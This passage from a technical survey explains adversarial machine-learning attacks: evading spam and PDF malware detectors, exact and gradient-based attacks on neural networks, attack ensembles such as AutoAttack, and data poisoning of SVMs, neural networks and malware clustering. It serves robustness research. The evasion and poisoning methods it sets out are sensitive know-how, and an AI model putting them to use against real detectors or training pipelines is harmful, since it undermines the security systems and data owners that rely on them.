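| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The running time grows with the number of units in the gap times the number of possible changes. Finer units bring the result as close to the optimum as the tester likes, but they make the table wider. This is compatible with NP-hardness because an exact answer may require a very large number of units.

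The spammer can rule out some messages without a search, because no combination of changes can have a better ratio of gain to cost than the best single change. In the example that ratio is 2, so closing a gap of 5 costs at least 2.5, and a spammer who values success at 2 can give up immediately.

The experiments also tried two disguises besides adding words at a cost of 1 each. In one, added words cost 0.1 per character. In the other, the spammer replaced words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary at a cost of 1 each. When all words cost the same, the spammer can add those that lower the score most, so the shortcut is exact. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages from the linguistics list each filter missed under the mildest penalty.

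| Disguise | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter designed for the attack adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into the one received. Synonyms helped the spammer less against the ordinary filter, perhaps because most words have few of them. Computing the disguise took about half a second per email when the spammer's cost depended on length, and under 5 milliseconds in the other two versions. Dalvi and colleagues also used a second collection of 1,431 emails, more than half of them spam. There the attacks made the ordinary filter's average utility negative, meaning that it lost more from its mistakes than it gained from its correct decisions.

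### Exact search in neural networks

Many neural networks consist of weighted sums and units that output $\max(h,0)$, where $h$ is the unit's input. Engineers call these rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output of $h$. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is linear in its input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this property to search for the optimal attack. If $h$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, they describe the unit's output $y$ by

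$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge h,\quad y\le ua,\quad y\le h-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=h$. All the constraints are linear except the requirement that each $a$ be 0 or 1, so the attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Standard software solves such programs by fixing some of the $a$'s at 0 or 1 and letting the others take any value in between. If no solution to this relaxed problem fools the network, the software rules out that choice of fixed values.

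A small example has one input, one unit and the score $s(x)=1-2\max(x-1,0)$. The attacker starts at $x=0$ and may move by up to 2. When the unit is off ($x\le 1$), the score is 1. When it is on, the score falls as $x$ rises and reaches −1 at $x=2$. Comparing the two cases shows that the optimal attack moves to $x=2$.

A network in which $k$ units can switch has up to $2^k$ cases. Textbook complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Given numbers $b_1,\dots,b_n$ and a total $t$, consider the score

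$$s(x)=\sum_i\big[x_i-\max(2x_i-1,0)\big]+\Big|\sum_i b_ix_i-t\Big|,\qquad 0\le x_i\le1.$$

Each bracket equals the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$, which is zero only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The absolute value takes two more ReLUs. The score can therefore fall to 0 only if some of the numbers add up to exactly $t$. A fast algorithm that always found evading inputs would also quickly decide whether such a subset exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The same problem makes word features hard for Lowd and Meek's spammer.

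The problem is easier for many networks than in the worst case, because a small change to the input can switch only a few of the units on or off. In one digit-recognition network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only 121 could switch when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. The search took 3.5 seconds per image. A network of the same design, trained differently, had 546 such units and took 136 seconds.

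If the search finds no attack, this proves that none exists within the budget, and the proof is called a certificate. A faster method relaxes every $a$ to the range from 0 to 1 and never branches. The relaxed constraints allow outputs that the real network cannot produce. If $h$ can range from −1 to 3, for example, they allow an output of 0.75 at $h=0$, where the real output is 0. An image is certified safe if no change within the budget makes the relaxed network misclassify it. Otherwise, the method cannot determine whether the image is safe. On the small digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best such method could certify less than half the true distance to the nearest error when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel.

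The optimum lies between the best result found by an attack and the limit set by a certificate. The next table compares a projected gradient attack with the search by Tjeng and colleagues, which was limited to 20 minutes per image. The figures are percentages of images that each network got wrong.

| Network | Largest change | Gradient attack | Errors the search found | Errors certificates allow |
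|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Digits, same design, trained for larger changes | 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 48.98 |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 30.81 |
| Small colour photographs | 2/255 | 48.23 | 49.84 | 50.20 |

The gradient attack came close to the optimum on the first network but not on the second. The second network misclassified 26.13% of the images without any attack, and an optimal attacker could make it misclassify another 22.85%. The gradient attack missed more than two-fifths of these additional images. It was most likely to miss an image whose nearest error lay just inside the limit. For the fully connected network, the range from 14.36% to 30.81% is too wide to show how good either attack was.

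Tjeng and colleagues also applied exact search to a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and the search ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The network's designers had trained it to be easy to certify, and it misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images. Size alone therefore does not prevent exact search, but this result does not show that the method works on large networks that are also accurate.

### Following the gradient

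The projected gradient method gives up the guarantee and only needs a score whose gradient the attacker can calculate. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, apply it to evasion as follows:

1. Start from the original malicious input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score at the current point.
3. Move a small, fixed distance against the gradient.
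4. If the new point is outside the feasible domain, return to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat until a step no longer improves the objective noticeably.

For a linear classifier, the gradient points in the same direction at every input. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the gradient is a weighted sum with one term per support vector, and it changes with the input. For a neural network, the chain rule gives the gradient layer by layer.

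Biggio and colleagues worried about regions with no training data. Nothing in training forces the score to be sensible there, so the search may stall at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. If the attacker is following the score of a surrogate, the real classifier may also disagree with it in such a region. They therefore added a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The attacker minimises

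$$F(x')=\hat s(x')-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d(x',x_i)}{h}\Big),$$

where $\hat s$ is the true score or an estimate of it, $h$ sets how far the pull of each example reaches, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around $x'$.

They first demonstrated this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the extra term, the classifier soon labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the image hardly looked like one. With $\lambda=10$ the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. An attacker who knows a linear classifier exactly doesn't need this term, because it only diverts budget from lowering the score.

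Later attacks on image networks use the same loop with different steps. Close to the current point, the score is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights, so the best small step is the dual-norm solution for whichever norm limits the attack. The Basic Iterative Method repeats the sign-based step, which applies when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel value. The attack usually called PGD adds a random starting point within the domain. At each step, DeepFool moves to the boundary of the linear approximation, which is a distance $G/\|w\|_*$ away.

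Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping pixels by writing each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh v+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over $v$. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this method in 2022 as one of the interchangeable parts of their 576 attacks. It did worse in all 86 statistically significant comparisons, probably because the function's slope is almost zero for pixels near black or white, so the search can hardly change them.

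### Evading a PDF detector

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects labelled with keywords, and the detectors classified files by how often each keyword occurred. Removing an object may corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the feasible domain only allowed counts to increase. The budget was the total number of keywords the attack could add, up to 50.

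The team used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 legitimate files from the web. They split the files at random into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. Each training half contained about 100 different keywords. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as the budget grew.

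Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine, whatever its training settings. The attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the limit of 100, then moved on to the next. This procedure gives the exact solution for a linear score with a limit on total change. In most runs, the attack started with /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files.

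A support vector machine with a curved boundary was harder to evade than the linear detector, and the neural networks seemed much harder still, largely because the attack's search failed. Far from the boundary, a network's score may be almost flat, and the search stopped after a few steps on most of the malicious files. The extra term gave the search a direction to follow in such regions. With it set at $\lambda=500$, the attack evaded both kinds of nonlinear detector markedly more often, though it evaded the linear one less often.

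Attackers who did not know the detector did almost as well with a surrogate trained on only 100 files. The experiment changed keyword counts but did not test actual files with those counts. Biggio and colleagues argue that building such files is straightforward, for instance by inserting comments or embedding legitimate content.

### Where the gradient misleads

Some flat regions come from the function that produces the score. The networks in the PDF tests squeezed their output $h$ into the range from 0 to 1 with $s=1/(1+e^{-h})$, whose slope is $s(1-s)$. The slope is 0.25 at $s=0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $s=0.999$. An attacker with perfect knowledge can minimise $h$ instead of $s$, and the best attack is the same because $s$ always rises with $h$. This removes the flatness caused by the last step, though units inside the network may still cause flat regions.

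In the small ReLU example, the score is flat for every $x$ below 1, so a gradient attack that starts at 0 never moves, although $x=2$ evades. Restarting from random points can help. A starting point drawn evenly between −2 and 2 has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 1, from where the gradient leads to the optimum, and ten random starts all fail only about 5.6% of the time. Restarts help less when many features must all start in the right range. If ten features each had to start in the correct quarter of their range, fewer than one start in a million would work.

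The benefit of random restarts also depends on the norm. They improved the attack in 51 of the 83 significant comparisons run by Sheatsley and colleagues. When the limit was on the number of changed features, however, a random start used up most of the allowed changes at once because it altered nearly every feature.

The search can also fail because of its step size. It jumps over good points if the steps are too long, and may settle at the nearest local optimum if they are too short. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 1,000 steps at several fixed sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong.

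Their alternative, Auto-PGD, begins with steps twice as long as the largest allowed change. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. It then returns to the best point so far. With the logit margin as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 37 of 43 networks. The average gain was small. The networks classified 49.46% of attacked images correctly under Auto-PGD, compared with 50.42% under the best fixed-step version.

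Croce and Hein also changed the loss, because multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every prediction the same but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. They divide the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\frac{\max_{k\ne y}z_k-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For the earlier stop sign, with logits 5, 4 and 1, this is $-1/4$. If the network multiplied all its logits by 1,000, the value would still be $-1/4$.

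Some models have no useful gradient. A decision tree's score, for example, stays constant until a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds, then jumps. The attacker can search at random, as Square Attack does, or use the density of legitimate examples to guide the search, which Biggio and colleagues suggested but did not test. The attacker can also run the real model forwards but calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of the part that has none. This gradient is only as accurate as the approximation, so the attacker has to check every candidate on the real model.

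### Combining attacks

Since different attacks fail on different models, testers run several and count an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. The combined attack is at least as strong as its strongest member, and often stronger, because its members fool different images. Croce and Hein assembled such a set, AutoAttack, from four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn;
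- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack.

AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the figure reported by the defence's designers on 48 of 49 networks from published defences that make no random choices. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of them. On the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that the designers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

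The table shows four of the networks and the percentage of images each classified correctly. The first three recognise small colour photographs, and the last recognises digits.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Rescaled margin | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| 2 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
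| 3 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

On Network 1, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result, which suggests but does not prove that they are close to the optimum. On Network 2, random search beat all three despite using much less information about the network, so the network's gradients evidently mislead the attacker. Network 3 would have seemed almost immune if tested with cross-entropy alone, but it could be made to fail on every image. Across the 49 networks, the rescaled-margin attack was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points worse on some network.

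Certificates offer a rare check on the whole set. One of the study's digit-recognition networks came with a proof that it classifies at least 93.32% of the images correctly under any allowed attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a perfect attack could have lowered it by at most another 0.64 points.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds the optimum. Its four attacks are fixed, so a new defence may resist them all and still fail against an attack designed for that defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked set with one that a program assembles. It also notes that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists a defence's lowest accuracy under any known attack beside its AutoAttack result.

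Sheatsley and colleagues took the idea furthest with what they call the Pareto Ensemble Attack. For each budget $b$, it takes the result of whichever of their 576 attacks left the model with the lowest accuracy:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{PEA}}(b)=\min_{j}\ \mathrm{acc}_j(b).$$

Taking the lowest of all 576 accuracy curves at each budget gives a single curve. The area between it and an attack's curve measures how far that attack falls short over the whole range of budgets. No attack was best at every budget. On one digit-recognition network, for example, DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply with very small changes to the input but never brought it below 1%. Carlini and Wagner's attack brought it below 1%, but needed twice the Euclidean budget of the best new combination.

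Under a Euclidean limit, the ten best attacks on an ordinary digit network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a network trained to resist attacks. A tester who picks an attack by its results on undefended models may therefore choose one that works poorly on a defended model.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack is an upper bound only on the attacks in the collection. The true optimum may be stronger, and Sheatsley and colleagues say they did not compare the ensemble with provably worst-case attacks. The bound is also looser than it could be, because the ensemble uses one attack for the whole test set at each budget. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The Pareto curve shows 50% accuracy, but choosing the better attack for each image, as AutoAttack does, reduces accuracy to zero.

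### Accuracy under attack in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 defended networks from that ranking. The table gives the most robust network in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 labels, and ImageNet has larger photographs with 1,000 labels.

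| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 in 2020 scored 59.53%, so the record has since risen by almost 16 points. But all four networks in the table date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer in the ranking. The accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

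Robustness results hold only for the stated budgets. *VanillaBench* covers one budget for each kind of limit, while *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small CIFAR-10 network at four budgets. The network's accuracy ranged from 46.95% to 11.48% across those four.

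## Poisoning as a problem within a problem

Every change to the poisoning data changes the trained model, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of training. The attacker can use calculus to predict it exactly for some simple models, but researchers rely on approximations for neural networks. The largest experiments on language models use unoptimised attacks.

### Training inside the attack

Let $J(w;A')$ be the training loss of weights $w$ on the designer's own data plus the poisoning points $A'$, including any regularisation term. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, consider an attacker who wants as many errors as possible. In this report's notation, that attacker solves

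$$\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)}\ L\big(D_{\text{val}},w^\star(A')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\star(A')\in\arg\min_{w}J(w;A').$$

The first part is the general attack formula with perfect knowledge, and the constraint is ordinary training. This is a bilevel problem, and it has the form of a leader-follower game in which the attacker moves first and the training algorithm responds. If several weight vectors minimise $J$, the attacker has to use the one the algorithm finds.

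A model with a single weight shows what the attacker needs to know. The model predicts $y$ as $wx$, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors. The clean data follow $y=x$ exactly and have $\sum x_i^2=4$, so training gives $w=1$. The attacker adds one point with label −1 and chooses its feature $x_c$. The trained weight becomes

$$w^\star(x_c)=\frac{4-x_c}{4+x_c^2}.$$

The weight falls to 0.6 at $x_c=1$ and 0.25 at $x_c=2$. It reaches a minimum of about −0.06 near $x_c=8.5$, then rises towards 0 because a small weight best fits a very distant point with label −1.

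Suppose the validation loss is $(w-1)^2$. The point $x_c$ affects this loss only through training, so the attacker needs the derivative $dw^\star/dx_c$. An attacker who holds the weight at 0.6 would conclude that moving the point has no effect, because $x_c$ does not appear in the expression for the loss.

Retraining for every possible move would give the answer, but differentiating the condition for a training optimum is cheaper. At the optimum the derivative of the training loss is zero:

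$$4w-4+x_c(wx_c+1)=0.$$

This must remain true as $x_c$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $x_c$ is also zero:

$$(4+x_c^2)\frac{dw^\star}{dx_c}+2wx_c+1=0.$$

At $x_c=1$ this gives $dw^\star/dx_c=-2.2/5=-0.44$. Moving the point to 1.1 should lower the weight from 0.6 to 0.556, and retraining gives 0.557. By the chain rule, the validation loss rises at a rate of $2(0.6-1)(-0.44)\approx0.35$, so the attacker should move the point to the right.

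### The attack on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, apply the same idea to a model with many training points. A support vector machine computes the score

$$s(x)=\sum_j\alpha_jy_jK(x_j,x)+b,$$

where each label $y_j$ is 1 or −1, the kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and $\alpha_j$ is the influence of training point $j$, between 0 and a limit $C$. Let $r_i=y_is(x_i)-1$ be the amount by which point $i$ clears the margin. Training sorts the points into three groups:

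- points with $r_i>0$ clear the margin and have no influence ($\alpha_i=0$);
- points with $r_i=0$ lie on the margin and usually have an influence between 0 and $C$;
- points with $r_i<0$ violate the margin and have the full influence ($\alpha_i=C$).

Training also requires $\sum_j\alpha_jy_j=0$. The attacker fixes the label $y_c$ of the poisoning point and moves $x_c$ to increase the hinge loss on the validation set,

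$$g(x_c)=\sum_k\max(0,-r_k).$$

The simplest case is a poisoning point that violates its own margin, so that $\alpha_c=C$. If the attacker moves it only slightly, every training point stays in its group. The influences of the points on the margin can still change, and so can $b$, but these points must remain exactly on the margin. Write $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$, let $S$ be the set of points on the margin, and let $u$ be one coordinate of $x_c$. Differentiating the conditions gives

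$$Q_{SS}\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial u}+y_S\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}=-C\,\frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial u},\qquad y_S^\top\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial u}=0.$$

The term with $C$ is the disturbance that the moving point causes at the margin, and the other terms describe how the model adjusts to cancel it. The system has one equation for each point on the margin and one more, so it is usually much smaller than the training set. Its solution gives the gradient of the attack objective:

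$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}=-\sum_{k:\,r_k<0}\Big(Q_{kS}\frac{\partial\alpha_S}{\partial u}+y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}+C\,\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}\Big).$$

The attacker needs only the derivative of the kernel, so the method also works for curved boundaries.

The attacker first copies a training point and flips the copy's label. The attacker then moves the copy in small steps along the gradient, updating the trained model after each step, until the validation loss stops rising noticeably. The steps must be small because the formula fails once a point changes group. The starting point also matters, because if the poisoning point clears the margin, its influence drops to zero, the gradient vanishes, and the search ends.

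The team tested linear classifiers on three pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier had 100 training images, the attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set contained about 2,000 images per digit. In the example runs, a single poisoning point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an ordinary label flip, but most of the damage came from moving the point afterwards. For example, the attack straightened the bottom of a 7 until it resembled a 1.

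These numbers are for an attacker who controlled one point, about 1% of the training data, and had the advantage of knowing all the rest. With more poisoning points the error kept growing, but it varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. They also point out that a spammer cannot choose how users label his messages.

### Flipping labels

An attacker who can change only labels faces a discrete version of the problem. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. The new labels are $y_i'=(1-2z_i)y_i$, and the budget requires $\sum_iz_i\le m$. Some systems let outsiders change labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users confirm or correct its decisions, so a malicious user can submit false corrections.

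Labels are discrete, so an attacker can't use a gradient to choose which ones to flip, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and each requires its own training run. A greedy attacker, who repeatedly makes whichever flip does the most damage, needs only $100+99+98+97+96=490$ runs to choose five.

The greedy choice can miss attacks that need several label flips. Suppose a filter gives each message the majority label of its three most similar training messages, and all three are labelled "spam". Reversing the decision takes two flips, so a greedy attacker sees no gain from any first flip and has no reason to make one.

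Experiments often use random flips as a baseline for optimised attacks. This baseline shows how much of the damage comes from the optimisation, but it gives little information about the best set of flips.

### Approximations for larger models

For a general model, differentiating the training condition gives

$$\nabla_{x_c}g=-(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_wJ)\,(\nabla_w^2J)^{-1}\,\nabla_wL.$$

This method is called implicit differentiation. The Hessian, $\nabla_w^2J$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. In the one-weight example, it is the number 5. With $p$ weights, storing the Hessian takes memory proportional to $p^2$, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a digit-recognition network with more than 450,000 weights. At four bytes per number, its Hessian would fill about 810 gigabytes.

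The attacker can avoid storing the matrix by solving $(\nabla_w^2J)v=\nabla_wL$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. A difference of two ordinary gradients approximates each product:

$$(\nabla_w^2J)\,z\approx\frac{\nabla_wJ(w+hz)-\nabla_wJ(w)}{h}.$$

This saves memory, but the formula still assumes that training has reached an optimum. Neural network training usually stops earlier, so the predicted response can be wrong.

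Unrolling drops that assumption and differentiates the training steps themselves. If training takes $T$ steps $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla_wJ(w_t)$, the attacker runs them forwards and stores the weights. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) sets out the backward pass. It starts with $a=\nabla_wL(w_T)$ and $q=0$, and for each step from last to first it updates

$$q\leftarrow q-\eta\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_wJ(w_t))\,a,\qquad a\leftarrow a-\eta\,(\nabla_w^2J(w_t))\,a,$$

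where both updates use the old value of $a$. At the end, $q$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoning point. It is exact for those $T$ steps, but the attacker has to store $T$ copies of the weights.

Training for fewer steps takes less computation but introduces an error. In the one-weight example with $x_c=1$, a starting weight of 0 and $\eta=0.1$, the response $dw_T/dx_c$ is −0.10 after one step, −0.39 after five and −0.437 after ten, compared with −0.44 at the optimum. Truncation gives the right sign here but underestimates the size. With many weights, it may also give the wrong direction.

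Back-gradient optimisation, the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, avoids storing the weights by running training in reverse to reconstruct each earlier $w_t$ when the backward pass needs it. Computing time still grows in proportion to $T$. Their pseudocode calculates each reverse step from the gradient at the later weights, which is accurate only when the steps are small. In the example, taking five steps forwards and then five such steps backwards gives a weight of 0.46 instead of the starting weight of 0. Reversing the steps exactly would require solving for the earlier weights.

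Gradient matching needs no simulated training at all. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be a loss that is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. One small training step on a poisoning point changes this loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla_wL_{\text{adv}}\cdot\nabla_w\ell_{\text{poison}}.$$

The attacker therefore shapes the poisoning point so that its gradient points in the same direction as $\nabla_wL_{\text{adv}}$. If the attacker's gradient is (3, 4), a poisoning gradient of (4, 3) achieves 96% of the largest reduction in $L_{\text{adv}}$ possible for its length, while one of (4, −3) achieves no reduction. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) regards most other poisoning methods as heuristics for the bilevel problem and reports that a gradient-matching attack improved on MetaPoison, an earlier attack on neural networks.

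| Method | What it computes | Main cost | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | Response of a fully trained model | A linear system with one equation per weight | The effects of stopping training early |
| Truncated unrolling | Response after $T$ training steps | Memory for $T$ copies of the weights | Training after step $T$ |
| Back-gradient optimisation | Response after $T$ steps, from reconstructed weights | Time for $T$ reverse steps | Training after step $T$ and reconstruction errors |
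| Gradient matching | Immediate push of the poison on given weights | A few gradient calculations per update | How the poison changes the weights as training continues |

*Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) instead replaces the training condition with a penalty that grows with the size of the training gradient. The attacker then adjusts the poison and the weights together, without inverting the Hessian or storing a training run.

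All these methods give local directions, so none guarantees the best attack, even when its gradient is exact. They also usually improve one point at a time or start from arbitrary training examples. The designer can also respond to the poison by retuning the regularisation weight, which an attack that assumes a fixed weight ignores. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* models this retuning on the poisoned data and calculates the weight's gradient with the same backward pass.

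### What back-gradient attacks achieved

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested their method on small spam and ransomware datasets, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoning points. On the spam data, poisoning raised the error rates of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%.

They then poisoned a linear classifier of all ten digits, with 1,000 clean training images. Sixty poisoning points almost doubled its error rate, while random label flips did much less damage. In a separate attack, they tried to make the classifier read 8s as 3s. With 40 poisoning points, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error rate on 3s rose only slightly.

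The convolutional network with 450,000 weights resisted poisoning much better. Adding ten poisoning points to its training set of 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 barely increased its error rate. In the same setting, ten poisoning points raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

This is weak evidence that deep networks are safe from indiscriminate poisoning. The experiment used one small network, three digits and a budget of less than 1%, and the attack may have failed because its gradients were poor. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for a more systematic evaluation.

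### Averaging over training runs

Even an attacker who knows the designer's data and algorithm may not know the random choices made during training. A neural network starts from random weights and usually sees its examples in random order. If $\omega$ stands for these choices, the attacker should maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\omega}\Big[L\big(D_{\text{val}},w_T(A';\omega)\big)\Big].$$

This is the original formula with $\omega$ as the unknown part of $\theta$. The attacker can approximate the expectation by simulating several training runs and averaging the gradients of the attack objective.

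Suppose moving a poisoning point to the right raises the validation loss by 3 in one run and lowers it by 2 in another, while moving it up raises the loss by 1 in both. An attacker who simulates only the first run moves the point to the right, which raises the loss by an average of 0.5 over the two runs. Averaging over both runs shows that moving it up is better, with an average gain of 1.

The attacker should average the losses or their gradients, not the weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a network with the average of their weights may compute a different function. Averaging requires one simulated training run per draw of $\omega$ for every update of the poison. If the attacker uses only a few draws, the poison may work well on those runs but poorly on the real one.

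### Poisoning a clustering

Clustering algorithms often have no useful gradient, because a point stays in one cluster until a small change moves it to another. In their 2013 paper on clustering, Biggio and colleagues add that even k-means, a well-understood algorithm, depends so heavily on its random starting position that its response to an attack is almost impossible to predict. They chose to attack single-linkage clustering, which security researchers used widely.

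Single-linkage clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. This produces a tree of merges, which the analyst cuts at some distance to obtain the final clusters. An attacker can join two clusters by placing a point between them. If their nearest members are 4 apart and the cut is at 3, the clusters are separate, but a point halfway between those members is 2 from each and joins the clusters.

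With $k$ clusters, the tree shows the $k-1$ shortest links that the cut removed. Biggio and colleagues consider only the midpoints of these links and add one point at a time. They give three methods for choosing the midpoint. The slowest reruns the clustering for each midpoint and keeps the one that changes the clusters most. A faster method assumes that the midpoint will merge the clusters on either side and estimates the result. The third also estimates the result but gives each original point a probability of belonging to each cluster.

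Probabilities help when the attacker needs more than one point to join two clusters. If the clusters are 8 apart and the cut is at 3, a single point at the midpoint leaves two gaps of 4, so the clusters stay separate. Two evenly spaced points would leave gaps of about 2.7 and join them. An attacker who requires an immediate gain from each point would never add the first one, but the smoother estimate that probabilities provide can rise before the clusters join.

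The team tested the attacks on artificial data, on network statistics from malware and on images of the digits 0, 1 and 6. To favour the algorithm, they used the cut that best preserved the original clusters. The table gives the largest number of final clusters into which the algorithm split any one original cluster.

| Data | Share of attack points | Random points | Midpoints, with reruns | Midpoints, with probabilities |
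|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 20% | 1.15 | 2.40 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 5% | 1.00 | 1.49 | 2.76 |
| Digits | 1% | 1.00 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Random points had no effect on the malware or the digits, because the algorithm put each point in its own cluster. The midpoints did damage mostly by splitting clusters, probably because the algorithm had to cut at a shorter distance to keep the joined clusters apart. Adding just two attack points to roughly 1,000 digit images raised the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the maximum allowed. Nearly all the images in each resulting cluster still showed the same digit, so an analyst could recover much of the original grouping by merging the clusters by hand.

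The same paper includes an attack that hides samples in an existing cluster. The attacker moved images of the digit 3 towards the nearest 6, up to a maximum Euclidean distance. When this maximum was between about 3 and 4, the algorithm put the 3s and 6s together. Above 4, it separated some of them again, because images that had served as bridges had moved too far towards the 6s. A larger maximum distance cannot hurt an optimal attacker, so this reversal shows that this heuristic attack was not optimal.

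A year later, Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. In the configuration they tested, each feature recorded whether a program performed a certain kind of action. The attacker could add actions to a real malicious program but not remove any.

This restriction rules out a simple midpoint, so the attacker copies one of the two nearest programs and adds actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. After Malheur rescales each feature vector to length 1, the copy can end up farther from the two programs than they are from each other, in which case it fails as a bridge.

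The first dataset contained 3,131 programs collected up to 2009. The researchers used half to set the cut distance and attacked the clustering of the other half. With 2% attack samples, the strongest attack reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and with 5% it left a single cluster. Random additions had no effect. The clusters merged because the cut distance stayed fixed, whereas most of the damage in the 2013 tests came from splitting.

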